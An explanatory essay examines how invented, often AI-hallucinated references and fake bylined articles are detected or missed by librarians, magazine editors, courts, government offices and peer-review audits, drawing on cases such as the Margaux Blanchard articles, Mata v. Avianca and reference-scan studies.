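Librarians catch many invented sources because their task begins with trying to obtain the source, and they can't deliver an article that doesn't exist. A teacher can grade an essay and an editor can approve an article without opening anything on the reference list, so both need a reason to check. The Virginia librarian did not suspect AI at first but still discovered the fake by searching for the source.

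Invented references make up a larger share of the requests that reach librarians than of an ordinary reference list, because readers find most real sources themselves. Suppose readers want 1,000 references, of which ten are invented, and they find 90% of the real ones without help. They then ask a librarian for the remaining 99 real references and the ten invented ones, so the invented share rises from 1% to about 9%. Waite grew suspicious partly because the two missing references were recent, and her library usually has no trouble finding recent articles.

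This way of catching errors works only when someone asks for the source. An invented reference that nobody asks for can stay in a published article indefinitely, and the request that exposes it may come months after publication. Librarians who deliver articles also have no particular reason to notice when a real source fails to support the claim, because they only need to find the article and send it to the reader.

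## How editors miss invented articles and what alerts them

An editor can edit an article without contacting anyone it quotes. In 2025, at least six publications ran articles under the name Margaux Blanchard, and most of the articles described people nobody could later find.

### The Margaux Blanchard articles

In May 2025 the technology magazine Wired published an article about couples who held their weddings inside games such as Minecraft. It quoted "Jessica Hu", a 34-year-old wedding officiant in Chicago who supposedly specialised in online ceremonies. No such officiant appears to exist, according to *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025), a report for the trade publication Press Gazette. Mashable and Fast Company had both followed up Wired's story.

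In *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, Tobitt reports how Wired's managers later explained what had happened. The pitch offered an odd internet subculture, good pictures and a larger point about love and community, which is what the magazine looks for. During editing, Blanchard answered notes promptly and politely, and nothing alarmed the editor. A first-time contributor's article should generally get a fact-check and a second edit from someone more senior, but this one got neither a proper fact-check nor the senior edit.

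A few days after publication, Wired tried to pay Blanchard, who could not give enough information for the payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor became suspicious and ran the article through two AI detectors, which both classified it as probably written by a human. Staff then looked more closely at the story's details, exchanged more messages with Blanchard, and concluded that AI had fabricated the story. Wired took the article down two weeks after publishing it.

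The request for payment by PayPal gave somebody a reason to look into the people in the article, which the editor could have done when the first draft arrived. The request did not show that anything in the article was false, since honest freelancers ask for PayPal too.

In its notice, Wired said only that the article did not meet its editorial standards. Other editors therefore had no warning, and Blanchard kept pitching for months.

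### Editors who turned Blanchard down

In early August, Blanchard pitched a story to Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, which publishes long reported features. It was about "Gravemont", a former mining town in Colorado where death investigators supposedly trained on human remains. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT but was otherwise perfect for Dispatch. He searched for the town, found nothing, and asked how Blanchard had heard of it.

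Blanchard replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and claimed to have built the story from public records requests and conversations with former trainees. This was a clever answer because it made the lack of search results fit the story. Furedi asked to see the records requests, but Blanchard's next email ignored the question. The town does not exist. On 15 August Furedi accused Blanchard of publishing fabricated stories and alerted Press Gazette.

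Furedi had an easier fact to check than Wired did, because a real town shows up on maps and in public records, while a private person may leave little trace online. Searches for people can also mislead. One Blanchard article quoted "Kayla Reed", described as a Disneyland content creator with over 100,000 followers. When Tobitt searched for the name, the first result was a woman with 230 followers who had once posted about taking her children to Disneyland. A hurried editor might have accepted that as a match.

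Other editors found Blanchard out by asking questions. A section editor at a well-known magazine asked for a reporting plan and got vague answers that repeated the editor's phrases. The editor turned the pitch down and invented an example of the kind of source the magazine would have wanted. Blanchard then promised to interview the invented source. An editor called Mike asked for samples of earlier work and received two academic papers with Blanchard's name pasted over the real authors'. Mike said he might have fallen for the pitch if he had seen Blanchard's bylines in well-known publications.

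Les Perreaux, who edits the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, accepted an article by "Daniel Robson", apparently an AI-generated persona, because other Canadian outlets had already published him. Each editor took the previous publication as evidence that someone had checked him. Perreaux calls this a "trust cascade", according to *AI in journalism*, Tobitt's (2026) running record of such cases.

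After Furedi's tip, Press Gazette contacted the publications that had run Blanchard's work. Within two and a half hours, Business Insider took down two personal essays that had been online since April. It then reviewed other contributors and removed 38 essays in all.

### What alerted other newsrooms

Kevin Edwards edits the opinion section of the Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news outlet that published a column about the gig economy on 7 April 2026. In an editor's note, Edwards writes that the column had not seemed unusual. Then the author sent an invoice in another name. Edwards tried the social media links in the author's emails, and none of them worked. He searched for the name and found another editor who had realized the same writer was fake before publishing anything. Edwards then looked at other recent submissions, found a batch of AI-generated columns by other fake authors,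 and pulled three columns he had planned to run.

In 2026, Science magazine published an article by someone posing as Caroline Williams, a real British journalist. Its editors found out three months later, when they saw Williams's warnings online. The editors and the people in the article had dealt with the impostor only by email. Science has found no specific errors in the article, though two of its quotations had appeared in other writers' stories. Williams has seen the original draft and calls it "dry, clunky and badly written", so much of the published article's polish came from Science's editors.

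Two other well-known cases involved real journalists, whose invoices would have looked normal. One was a summer supplement, "Heat Index", that recommended 15 books in May 2025. Ten did not exist, by PEN America's count, although the authors named were real. The freelancer Marco Buscaglia had used AI to put the supplement together for King Features, a syndicate that sells comics and articles to newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer printed it on 15 May, according to the paper's article *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). The Chicago Sun-Times followed on 18 May. According to Futurism, a book podcaster, Tina Books, first shared the page, and the novelist Rachael King circulated it. NPR reproduces the podcaster's 20 May post. Eddie Kristan, the librarian who spoke to 404 Media, later received requests for books on the list.

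The other case involved a quotation. On 14 April 2026 the New York Times reported that the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre had called politicians who switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech. The next day a reader named Iris wrote to the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, to say the remark was not in any of Poilievre's March speeches. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* credits Iris, not the paper's editors, with spotting the error. The Times corrected it on 1 May. In the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the paper explains that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation.

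A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica made a similar mistake in early 2026. He pasted a software engineer's blog post into ChatGPT, ended up with a paraphrase among his notes, and published it as the engineer's own words. Both articles concerned real people, so checking that they existed would not have revealed the mistakes.

| Publication | Who noticed | First cue | When |
|---|---|---|---|
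| Wired | Its own staff | Writer could not complete the payment details | Days after publication |
| Dispatch | The editor | Pitch sounded like ChatGPT, and the town left no trace | Before commissioning |
| Business Insider | Press Gazette | Tip from Dispatch's editor | Four months after publication |
| Mississippi Free Press | The opinion editor | Invoice in another name | After publication |
| Science | Its editors | Warnings from the real journalist | Three months after publication |
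| Sun-Times and Inquirer | Readers | Books that the authors had not written | Two and five days after publication |
| New York Times | A reader | Quotation missing from the speeches | One day after publication |

### Do external cues work better than reading?

Warning signs from outside the text exposed the articles at Wired, Business Insider, the Mississippi Free Press and Science. Readers caught the other two published cases by comparing a specific title or quotation with what they knew or could look up. In all six cases, no editor at the publication found the problem by reading the article closely.

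Close reading may work more often than the known cases suggest, because an editor who rejects a fake pitch has no scandal to report. Suppose editors receive 100 fake pitches, reject 90 because of how they read, and publish ten. Invoices expose four of the ten, readers expose two, and nobody notices the rest. The public record would then contain six cases, none caught by close reading. It would omit the 90 that close reading stopped and the four that nobody noticed.

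Nobody has counted the rejections, but there seem to be many. *Mass hallucinations*, in the London newspaper City AM, reports that a desk head at a British tabloid told a City AM editor about "a blizzard" of AI pitches. The section editor who rejected Blanchard also receives many that are "super easy to detect". The published cases support a narrower claim, that more reading is unlikely to expose a fake once it has got past an editor's first reading.

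In several cases, editors who were suspicious of a writer's style went on to check the writer's claims. Türkiye Today, a news site, was suspicious of a pitch from Robson. It asked for a video call, which he refused, then examined his evidence and found it unreliable. Nicholas Hune-Brown, who edits The Local in Toronto, doubted that the freelancer Victoria Goldiee lived in the city. He contacted a doctor she said she had interviewed, and the doctor denied speaking to her. The Guardian and three other publications later removed articles by Goldiee.

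Editors can catch a false name through payment details only if the writer wants to be paid. The Ottawa Citizen published Robson three times without paying him, so it received no invoice. Payment details also tend to arrive after publication, though an editor could ask for them when commissioning the article. The Citizen now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person, which should stop an invented author but not a real one who trusts a chatbot's quotations.

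Editors have no access to some of the evidence outside an article's text. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that users in Iran had placed almost 100 articles under seven fake bylines in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI could see the ChatGPT accounts behind the articles, but editors could not. One Florida publisher had accepted a column without verifying its author because it came from a think tank that regularly sent him material.

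### What a full fact-check involves

At magazines that do a full fact-check, the checker is someone who had no part in reporting or editing the article. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) describes how this person goes through the article line by line and compares every claim with the writer's source material. The check covers names, figures, quotations, images and descriptions. The checker may also interview people again or look for new sources.

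At newspapers, the reporter is usually responsible for the facts, editors challenge claims that look doubtful, and copy editors check details such as spellings and statistics, normally without calling anyone. This catches many ordinary mistakes, but it relies on somebody noticing a doubtful claim, and a competent invention may not look doubtful.

A magazine fact-checker would have wanted Blanchard's notes for the Minecraft article and contact details for everyone in it. The notes alone might not have helped, because a writer who invents an interviewee can also invent a transcript. Calling the officiant would have been a better test. When the Toronto magazine The Grind challenged writers it suspected of using AI in 2025, some gave fake phone numbers for their interviewees, but an editor can detect a fake number by calling it.

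Fact-checkers earned an average of about $28 to $34 an hour in 2018, according to Borel and colleagues. At those rates, the $230 that Business Insider reportedly pays for a commissioned essay could cover about seven or eight hours of checking. But a ten-minute call to one interviewee would cost less than $6, and one call might be enough to reveal that an article's sources are invented.

These checkers are mostly non-experts. Columbia Journalism Review's *New study gives State of the Union on science fact-checking* (2018) reports that only 13% of those who checked science stories had a science degree. Non-experts can still check whether a source supports a claim, because they have the writer's material and paid time to read it. Knowledge matters more when a statement is accurate but misleading. For example, a treatment that cuts cases of a disease from two in 100 people to one has halved the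 risk, but a checker needs some statistics to see why "halved" could mislead readers.

### Why short and syndicated pieces get less checking

Only 34% of the science outlets that Borel and colleagues surveyed used dedicated fact-checkers, while 15% had copy editors check facts and the rest left it to reporters and editors. Outlets often put more effort into checking long features than short news, and around half did not check aggregated content, which summarises reporting from elsewhere. The figures are old, and journalists said fact-checking was already in decline when Borel and colleagues collected them.

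Editors can reasonably argue for checking short pieces less. These pieces earn little and have to come out quickly, and an error in a list of beach books harms fewer people than one in an investigation. Buyers of syndicated material can also assume that the seller has already checked it.

That assumption failed with "Heat Index". A vice president at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the supplement, and that the company had not historically reviewed inserts from King Features. Willison (2025) quotes the reason given, that they came from a newspaper publisher. The Inquirer's newsroom did not edit the supplement either, although the paper's name was on the cover. Bauder (2025) reports in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing Buscaglia's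 work. The Sun-Times had also lost a fifth of its staff to a buyout two months earlier.

Ten of the 15 books were invented, so an editor who looked up just one at random would have had a 67% chance of finding a fake, and one who looked up three would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one. Sampling works much less well when a long article contains a single false quotation, as the New York Times article apparently did.

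### How much AI text newspapers print

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) estimated how common AI-written news is, which scandals cannot show. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, they ran 186,507 online articles from the summer of 2025, drawn from 1,528 American newspapers, through Pangram, an AI detector. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI.

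Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so the result calls for caution. But false alarms probably explain little of it, since the detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's release.

In the same summer, Pangram flagged about 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of other articles at the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, not staff. Many may have used AI only to polish their own arguments.

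Russell and colleagues also checked facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and five of the human-labelled ones. AI may not account for the whole difference, because AI-labelled articles come more often from small papers, which may also have fewer editors.

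An editor who can check only a few articles would do well to start with the flagged ones. Checking only those would be a mistake, though, because human-written articles are much more common. If the rates in the two samples hold for the whole collection, about 2.1% of all articles are AI-generated and contain a false claim, while about 4.5% are human-written and contain one. Excluding mixed articles, roughly two-thirds of the articles with false claims would be labeled human-written. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on only five human-written articles.

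### Wikipedia articles with real sources

Newspaper articles rarely include a reference list, but Wikipedia requires sources that readers can check. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) is by Wiki Education, which brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, many of them university students. The organisation ran 3,078 new articles from its programs through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178. About half of its staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

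Only 7% of the 178 flagged articles cited invented sources, which the staff had expected to find. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant sources for information those sources did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Checking only whether the sources existed would have caught about 12 articles, while checking whether they supported the text caught about 120 or more.

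Wiki Education did not review unflagged articles for comparison, so it is unclear how much worse the flagged ones were than ordinary student work. Beginners also misread sources when they write without AI. Still, it would be surprising if students who wrote their own text got nearly every citation wrong.

Most of the edits that the staff eventually reversed had looked acceptable on a quick read. The staff had to open the sources to find the problem, and the review took far longer than the students had probably spent writing. The staff also proposed deleting some articles because AI had hallucinated all of their content, but Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who can overrule such decisions, cancelled several of the proposals.

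Volunteers tightened their rules in March 2026, when they banned adding chatbot text to English Wikipedia, except for translation and light copyediting, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). After problems with AI-assisted translations from a group called OKA, volunteers also agreed to block any of its translators who received four warnings in six months for content that fails verification, 404 Media reports.

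Wiki Education now treats a flag from Pangram as a reason to check the text, not as proof that AI wrote it. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the student to quote the passage that supports each claim. A student who has read the source can do this fairly quickly, and the reviewer then only has to compare each quoted passage with the student's sentence. If the student can support every claim, the text may go back into the article, even if AI wrote it.

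## How courts and public offices catch or miss invented sources

To persuade a judge, a lawyer files a brief that cites earlier decisions as reasons. The opposing lawyer can answer the brief before the judge rules, whereas a newspaper article reaches readers before any opponent has had a chance to attack it. In the United States, the judge usually has help from a law clerk, a junior lawyer who does research and drafts rulings. An invented case can therefore affect the result only if the filer, the opponent, the clerk and the judge all fail to catch it.

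The opponent, the clerk and the judge can each check citations, but they catch fewer fakes if each assumes that somebody else has looked. If each looked up half of all citations, independently of the others, only one fake in eight would get past all three. If each checked only one citation in five, about half of the fakes would get through, the same share as if one person checked half of the citations.

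### What each checker can look up

An American case citation shows where a decision is printed. In "15 Cal.App.5th 788", 15 is the volume in a series of published decisions and 788 is the page where the case should start. Anyone who has the series can turn to that page and see whether the case is there.

Law firms and courts can use the subscription databases Westlaw and Lexis, but, as Liu and colleagues point out, people who represent themselves usually can't. Court decisions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' own system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial providers can bill up to $100 for a search. CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit, has gaps. In Liu and colleagues' test material, 132 correct citations returned nothing there, so a person with no other source could easily have taken real cases for fakes. Free copies of decisions often lack page numbers,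 which makes it harder to check a quotation against the page cited.

Canada has a free public database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge can't assume that someone without a lawyer can check a case that easily.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 ChatGPT case, the judge attached one of the fake cases to the ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library, the paid databases Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the invented decision's full text, with links to other fake cases, but replaced the text with an image within days. They now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented citations. Only one other court has cited the fake decision, in a ruling about the danger of such cases.

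### Who has a reason to look

Checking is easiest for the filer, who can leave out a case they can't find. Filers also risk a fine. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) cites a New York judge who put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000 in April 2025, and an Oregon court that imposed $15,500 that December. But lawyers who failed to check often tell courts they had no time, and many people without lawyers don't know that a chatbot can make up a case.

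The opponent has the most to gain from finding a fake citation, since it discredits the other side's argument and may also bring in money. An Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. But the opponent's client normally pays for the hours spent looking. Opponents are also used to assuming that cited cases exist, which LawNext, a site about legal technology, notes was fairly safe before chatbots. Lawyers still had reason to read a case, because it might not support the argument, but those who didn't were unlikely to miss an invented one.

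Judges and clerks need to get the law right but have little time for each filing. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote in 2025 that the court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". But one tribunal, in a decision in Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases, told the parties that it checks every case either side cites.

### When the opponent misses the fakes

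In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal caught false quotations that everyone before it had missed. Noland, a leasing agent, had sued over her pay, lost, and appealed. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in her lawyer's opening brief, 21 were false. Most of the cases were real, so checking whether each one existed would have exposed only a few of the problems. For example, the brief quoted a real case, *Schimmel v. Levin*, on repeated requests for summary judgment (a decision without a trial), but the case never mentions summary judgment.

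Noland's lawyer wrote drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, ran the result through other AI systems to look for errors, and filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions. The defendants' lawyers answered the arguments and seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court ordered Noland's lawyer to explain them. The court ordered Noland's lawyer to pay it a $10,000 penalty but not to pay the defendants' legal fees, because the defendants' lawyers had not alerted it to the false citations and had not documented what they had spent.

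The opposing lawyer answered the brief without noticing that nearly every quotation in it was false, possibly because its argument was weak. Noland's main point contradicted a 2005 decision of the California Supreme Court, so the defendants could win by relying on that decision without reading *Schimmel*. If chatbots tend to invent authority where little real authority exists, opponents will often have a good answer to a brief without reading the cases it cites.

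Judges have since begun asking opposing lawyers why they missed fake citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Landberg v. City of New York* (2026), in which a woman who said she had tripped on a loose brick sued a landowner and the city. Her lawyer's appeal brief cited at least three cases that appeared to be fictitious and misrepresented ten others. The judges found these errors while preparing for the hearing. The city's lawyer explained that she had read the brief but focused on the part about the city. That is a reasonable way to spend a client's money, but it can mean that a brief gets less checking when there are two defendants than when there is one.

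In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* (2026), roughly half of the cases in a brief did not exist or were falsely labelled as decisions of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case. The judges suggested that the government's lawyers could have been more diligent. A Texas court had already written in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025) that it expects every party to report such errors. UIC Law Library reads these rulings as a trend towards making each side check the other's citations, although lawyers have no general duty to police an opponent's filings.

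Such a duty would not help when the other side has no lawyer, as in *Cojom v. Roblen*, another American case. The court is then the only one left with the training and the database to check citations. This may be getting more common. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. In the categories Cohen-Sasson examined more closely, complaints that showed signs of AI drafting also contained more citations, which gives a defendant's lawyer more to look up. A plaintiff without a lawyer is also badly placed to catch a fake citation from the defence.

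### When the opponent catches them

After fake citations are caught, the side that filed them sometimes submits more fabricated material. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers and the court both questioned the citations. Charlotin records that the lawyers who had filed them at first stood by the cases and handed over what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In *LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal that NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes, the lender's lawyer found six non-existent cases in the opening brief. The other side called them citation or formatting errors and went on to cite more, bringing the total to 23. In an Indiana case against Santander, a lender, the plaintiff got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further hallucinations.

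These cases show that asking for a copy of a doubtful source, as a teacher might, isn't always enough. A filer who trusts the chatbot may ask it for the copy, and the chatbot can supply something that looks like a court decision. Whoever doubts the citation has to look it up somewhere the filer doesn't control.

A judge may also ignore a warning that a cited case is invented. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had sought a protective order for her young son against his father. The father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited "Enrique M. v. Angelina V. (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788" and misstated what counts as abuse. The mother's lawyer promptly told the judge that the case did not exist and the brief misstated the law.

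The judge ruled for the father anyway, in words copied from the brief. The ruling changed "Bethany", the mother's name, to "Mother" but kept the fictitious case and a missing space after a section symbol. The appeal court reversed the ruling in May 2026, about 17 months later, and ordered a new judge to take over. A real custody case from 2004 has the same name as the fictitious one, so a clerk who searched only for the name would have found the real case and might have stopped there. The appeal court's opinion never mentions AI, and the citation may have been a human mistake.

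### How a fake becomes part of a ruling

Judges often ask a lawyer to draft the order that they will sign, so invented cases in the lawyer's draft can end up in the court's decision. *Torres Campos v. Munoz* was a dispute between former partners over a dog called Kyra. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026), Munoz's lawyer was the first to cite cases that did not exist. Torres's lawyer didn't notice and included them in a proposed order that decided the dispute against Torres, and the judge relied on them.

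The appeal court agreed that this was an error but upheld the order. According to ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases*, Torres's side had submitted the draft containing the fake cases and objected to them much too late. The mother in *H. C.*, whose lawyer had objected at once, won her appeal. Checking an opponent's citations can therefore help even when the trial judge ignores the objection, because it is on record for the appeal court.

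Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* describes how an invented case gains credibility as it moves from one legal document to the next. The invented case in *Torres Campos* seems to have started in a Reddit post. Once it appeared in a client's sworn statement or a draft order, it seemed to have been through the legal process, so the next reader assumed that the court or the other lawyer had checked it. Editors made the same mistake when they took a freelancer's earlier bylines as proof that somebody had verified the writer.

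False material can also come from the judge's own office. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the errors, which included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and false quotations attributed to defendants. The judges told the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, in letters that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search engine. Both orders had gone out without the offices' usual review.

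Lawyers in the two cases noticed the court's errors, a reversal of the usual roles. The losing side has a strong reason to read an order closely for grounds to challenge it. The winning side has much less reason to, and someone who loses without a lawyer may not know how. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with the cited cases printed and attached. Neals has banned AI for drafting opinions and orders and added several levels of review.

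### What the case counts can show

Charlotin's database is the main source of figures on hallucinated material in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court or tribunal "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few judgment calls, and doesn't try to track every fake citation.

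A case therefore enters the database only after somebody has noticed the problem and a court has written about it. The database omits fakes that nobody noticed, that a judge silently ignored, or that the parties dealt with by settling, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate. If each case stood for one filing, the 2,334 known filings would be equally consistent with a true total of 2,500, with about 7% missed, and a total of 25,000, with about 91% missed. To estimate the rate, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained.

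The trend is also hard to read. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". That may be right, but some of the decline is probably due to cases being added late. The four quarters add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government reported only 712 on 29 December 2025. Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then, so the counts for the latest quarters are likely to grow as well.

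The kind of error may be changing too. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a February 2026 opinion by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. These are harder to notice than a case that doesn't exist, so a fall in detected errors could mean either that there are fewer errors or that the errors are harder to catch.

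*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), uses a looser rule and includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones. Lee warns that an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI. Of the 100 entries, 24 come from the Employment Tribunal, 21 from the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against many government decisions, and 17 from the High Court. Lee classes 64 entries under people or companies without separate lawyers, 18 under lawyers and their firms, and the rest as mixed or unclear. He says these shares can't show which group makes more errors.

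The same caution applies to a widely quoted figure about American lawyers. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, drawn from Charlotin's database in October 2025. Of the 129 firms or government offices in those cases, 90% were lawyers working alone or firms with up to 25 lawyers. That figure is a share of the firms and offices, not of the cases, and it excludes the 160 US cases then in the database in which a person without a lawyer had filed the material.

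Pfefferkorn suggests that overworked lawyers in small offices are especially tempted by tools marketed as time-saving. That is plausible, but small practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would supply many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careless. Large firms may also catch more fakes before filing because their lawyers have colleagues to check drafts, which would raise small firms' share of the cases. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many briefs each kind of firm files. Pfefferkorn also found that 56% of the cases involved the plaintiff's lawyer and 31% the defendant's, but these shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many briefs each side files.

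Nobody seems to have published a count of who discovers invented sources. Bloomberg Government reports that opponents often point them out and judges sometimes find them, but gives no figures. Pfefferkorn's sample includes cases flagged by opponents, courts or both, without separating them. A few entries in Charlotin's database show who found the fakes. For example, Citibank's lawyers found them in a Minnesota case, and the judge found them in a California case about a farm company. Someone could probably produce a useful count for the whole database by reading the rulings, but it would leave out cases where an opponent telephoned the other side and got a quiet correction, because no court wrote about them.

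### Officials outside the courts

Government lawyers make these mistakes too. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, had cited an invented case to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper's understanding that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Such cases were rare in the American data when Pfefferkorn analysed it. The 129 firms included two government offices and no prosecutors.

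Some evidence comes from public bodies that decide disputes. Seven of Lee's 100 entries concern the UK Intellectual Property Office, which handles trade marks and patents, or appeals from its decisions. Charlotin lists a Quebec tribunal case against the minister responsible for social assistance, in which a person without a lawyer relied on a false quotation from a legal rule and on a law no longer in force. Like courts, these bodies have to decide between two sides and give reasons, so a fake can leave a written trace.

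Most office work leaves no such record. A benefits officer, planning officer or records clerk who receives a letter citing an invented ruling may spot the invention, ignore the citation or believe it, and none of these outcomes would put the letter into Charlotin's database. The court figures therefore can't show how large the problem is in such offices. Evidence would have to come from the offices themselves, perhaps from a blind test like the one with exam markers at the University of Reading. An office could add a known number of invented references to test files and count how many its staff caught.

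In the best-known failure in a public office, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report in July 2025 that cited invented sources. The department had commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, later noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book the colleague had never written. He also found other references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

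Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and supplied a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Marie Atallah said much the same about the article on bowel surgery. If the recommendations didn't depend on the invented sources, it is unclear why the report cited them.

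The officials who accepted the report could have looked up the book in a library catalogue in a few minutes, without knowing any welfare law. But when a department hires a consultant, no opponent gains by finding a mistake, and the department pays partly so that its own staff don't have to do the research. Rudge knew the field and the supposed author and noticed the false title at once, but the department had already published the report.

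## How many false references pass peer review

Academic papers allow a better estimate of the share of fake references that go unnoticed, which court databases and newsroom scandals can't show. Nearly every paper ends with a list of references, and large public indexes cover most of the works listed, so software can look up every entry, including those no reader doubted. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) puts the cost of one large scan at about four US cents a paper.

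Most journals and conferences use peer review, in which researchers from the same field read a paper and advise whether to publish it. Reviewers have the subject knowledge that a court clerk or a hospital librarian lacks, but journals and conferences rarely ask them to check the references.

### Counting references that match nothing

Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers came from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), three preprint servers where researchers post work before or without peer review. The rest were a 10% sample of recent articles from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, and had all appeared in peer-reviewed publications.

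The team's software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in the Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex indexes, allowing for small differences in wording. This found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to news articles, reports and other things that the indexes don't cover, which left 2.33% unmatched. Re-extracting garbled titles reduced that to 1.54%, and the team searched Google Scholar for the rest.

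Many of the references that still matched nothing are real. Software misreads some titles, and authors translate others from languages that the indexes cover badly. These mismatches occurred at a fairly steady rate until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that rate as background and count only the rise since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. They also compare references to the same journals and conferences over time, so that a shift towards citing obscure journals doesn't look like a rise in invented references.

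Suppose 0.3% of references matched nothing before ChatGPT and 0.7% match nothing now. The estimated share of invented references is the difference, 0.4%, or four in every seven unmatched references. This method avoids counting every failed search as a fake, but it doesn't identify which references are invented, so it can't show that any particular author cited something that doesn't exist.

The method also assumes that nothing else has made real references harder to match since 2022. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had eight students search the web, without chatbots, for 100 unmatched references from each archive. The share the students judged to be invented roughly matched the method's prediction.

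| Archive | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references across the four archives in 2025. Their data stop in August, so they projected the last four months from the growth up to then. Nearly two-thirds of the invented references in August were in PubMed Central, so most that month were in papers that had already passed peer review.

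In another audit of PubMed Central, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked about 125 million references for *The Lancet*. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. That total covers 2023 to early 2026, but it is half of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 alone.

Topaz's team looked for individual references that it could show to be false, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without identifying specific cases. Their figure of 146,932 is much less precise than it looks, but the students' searches make it unlikely to be wrong by enough to close the gap. The *Lancet* count therefore probably leaves out most of the invented references.

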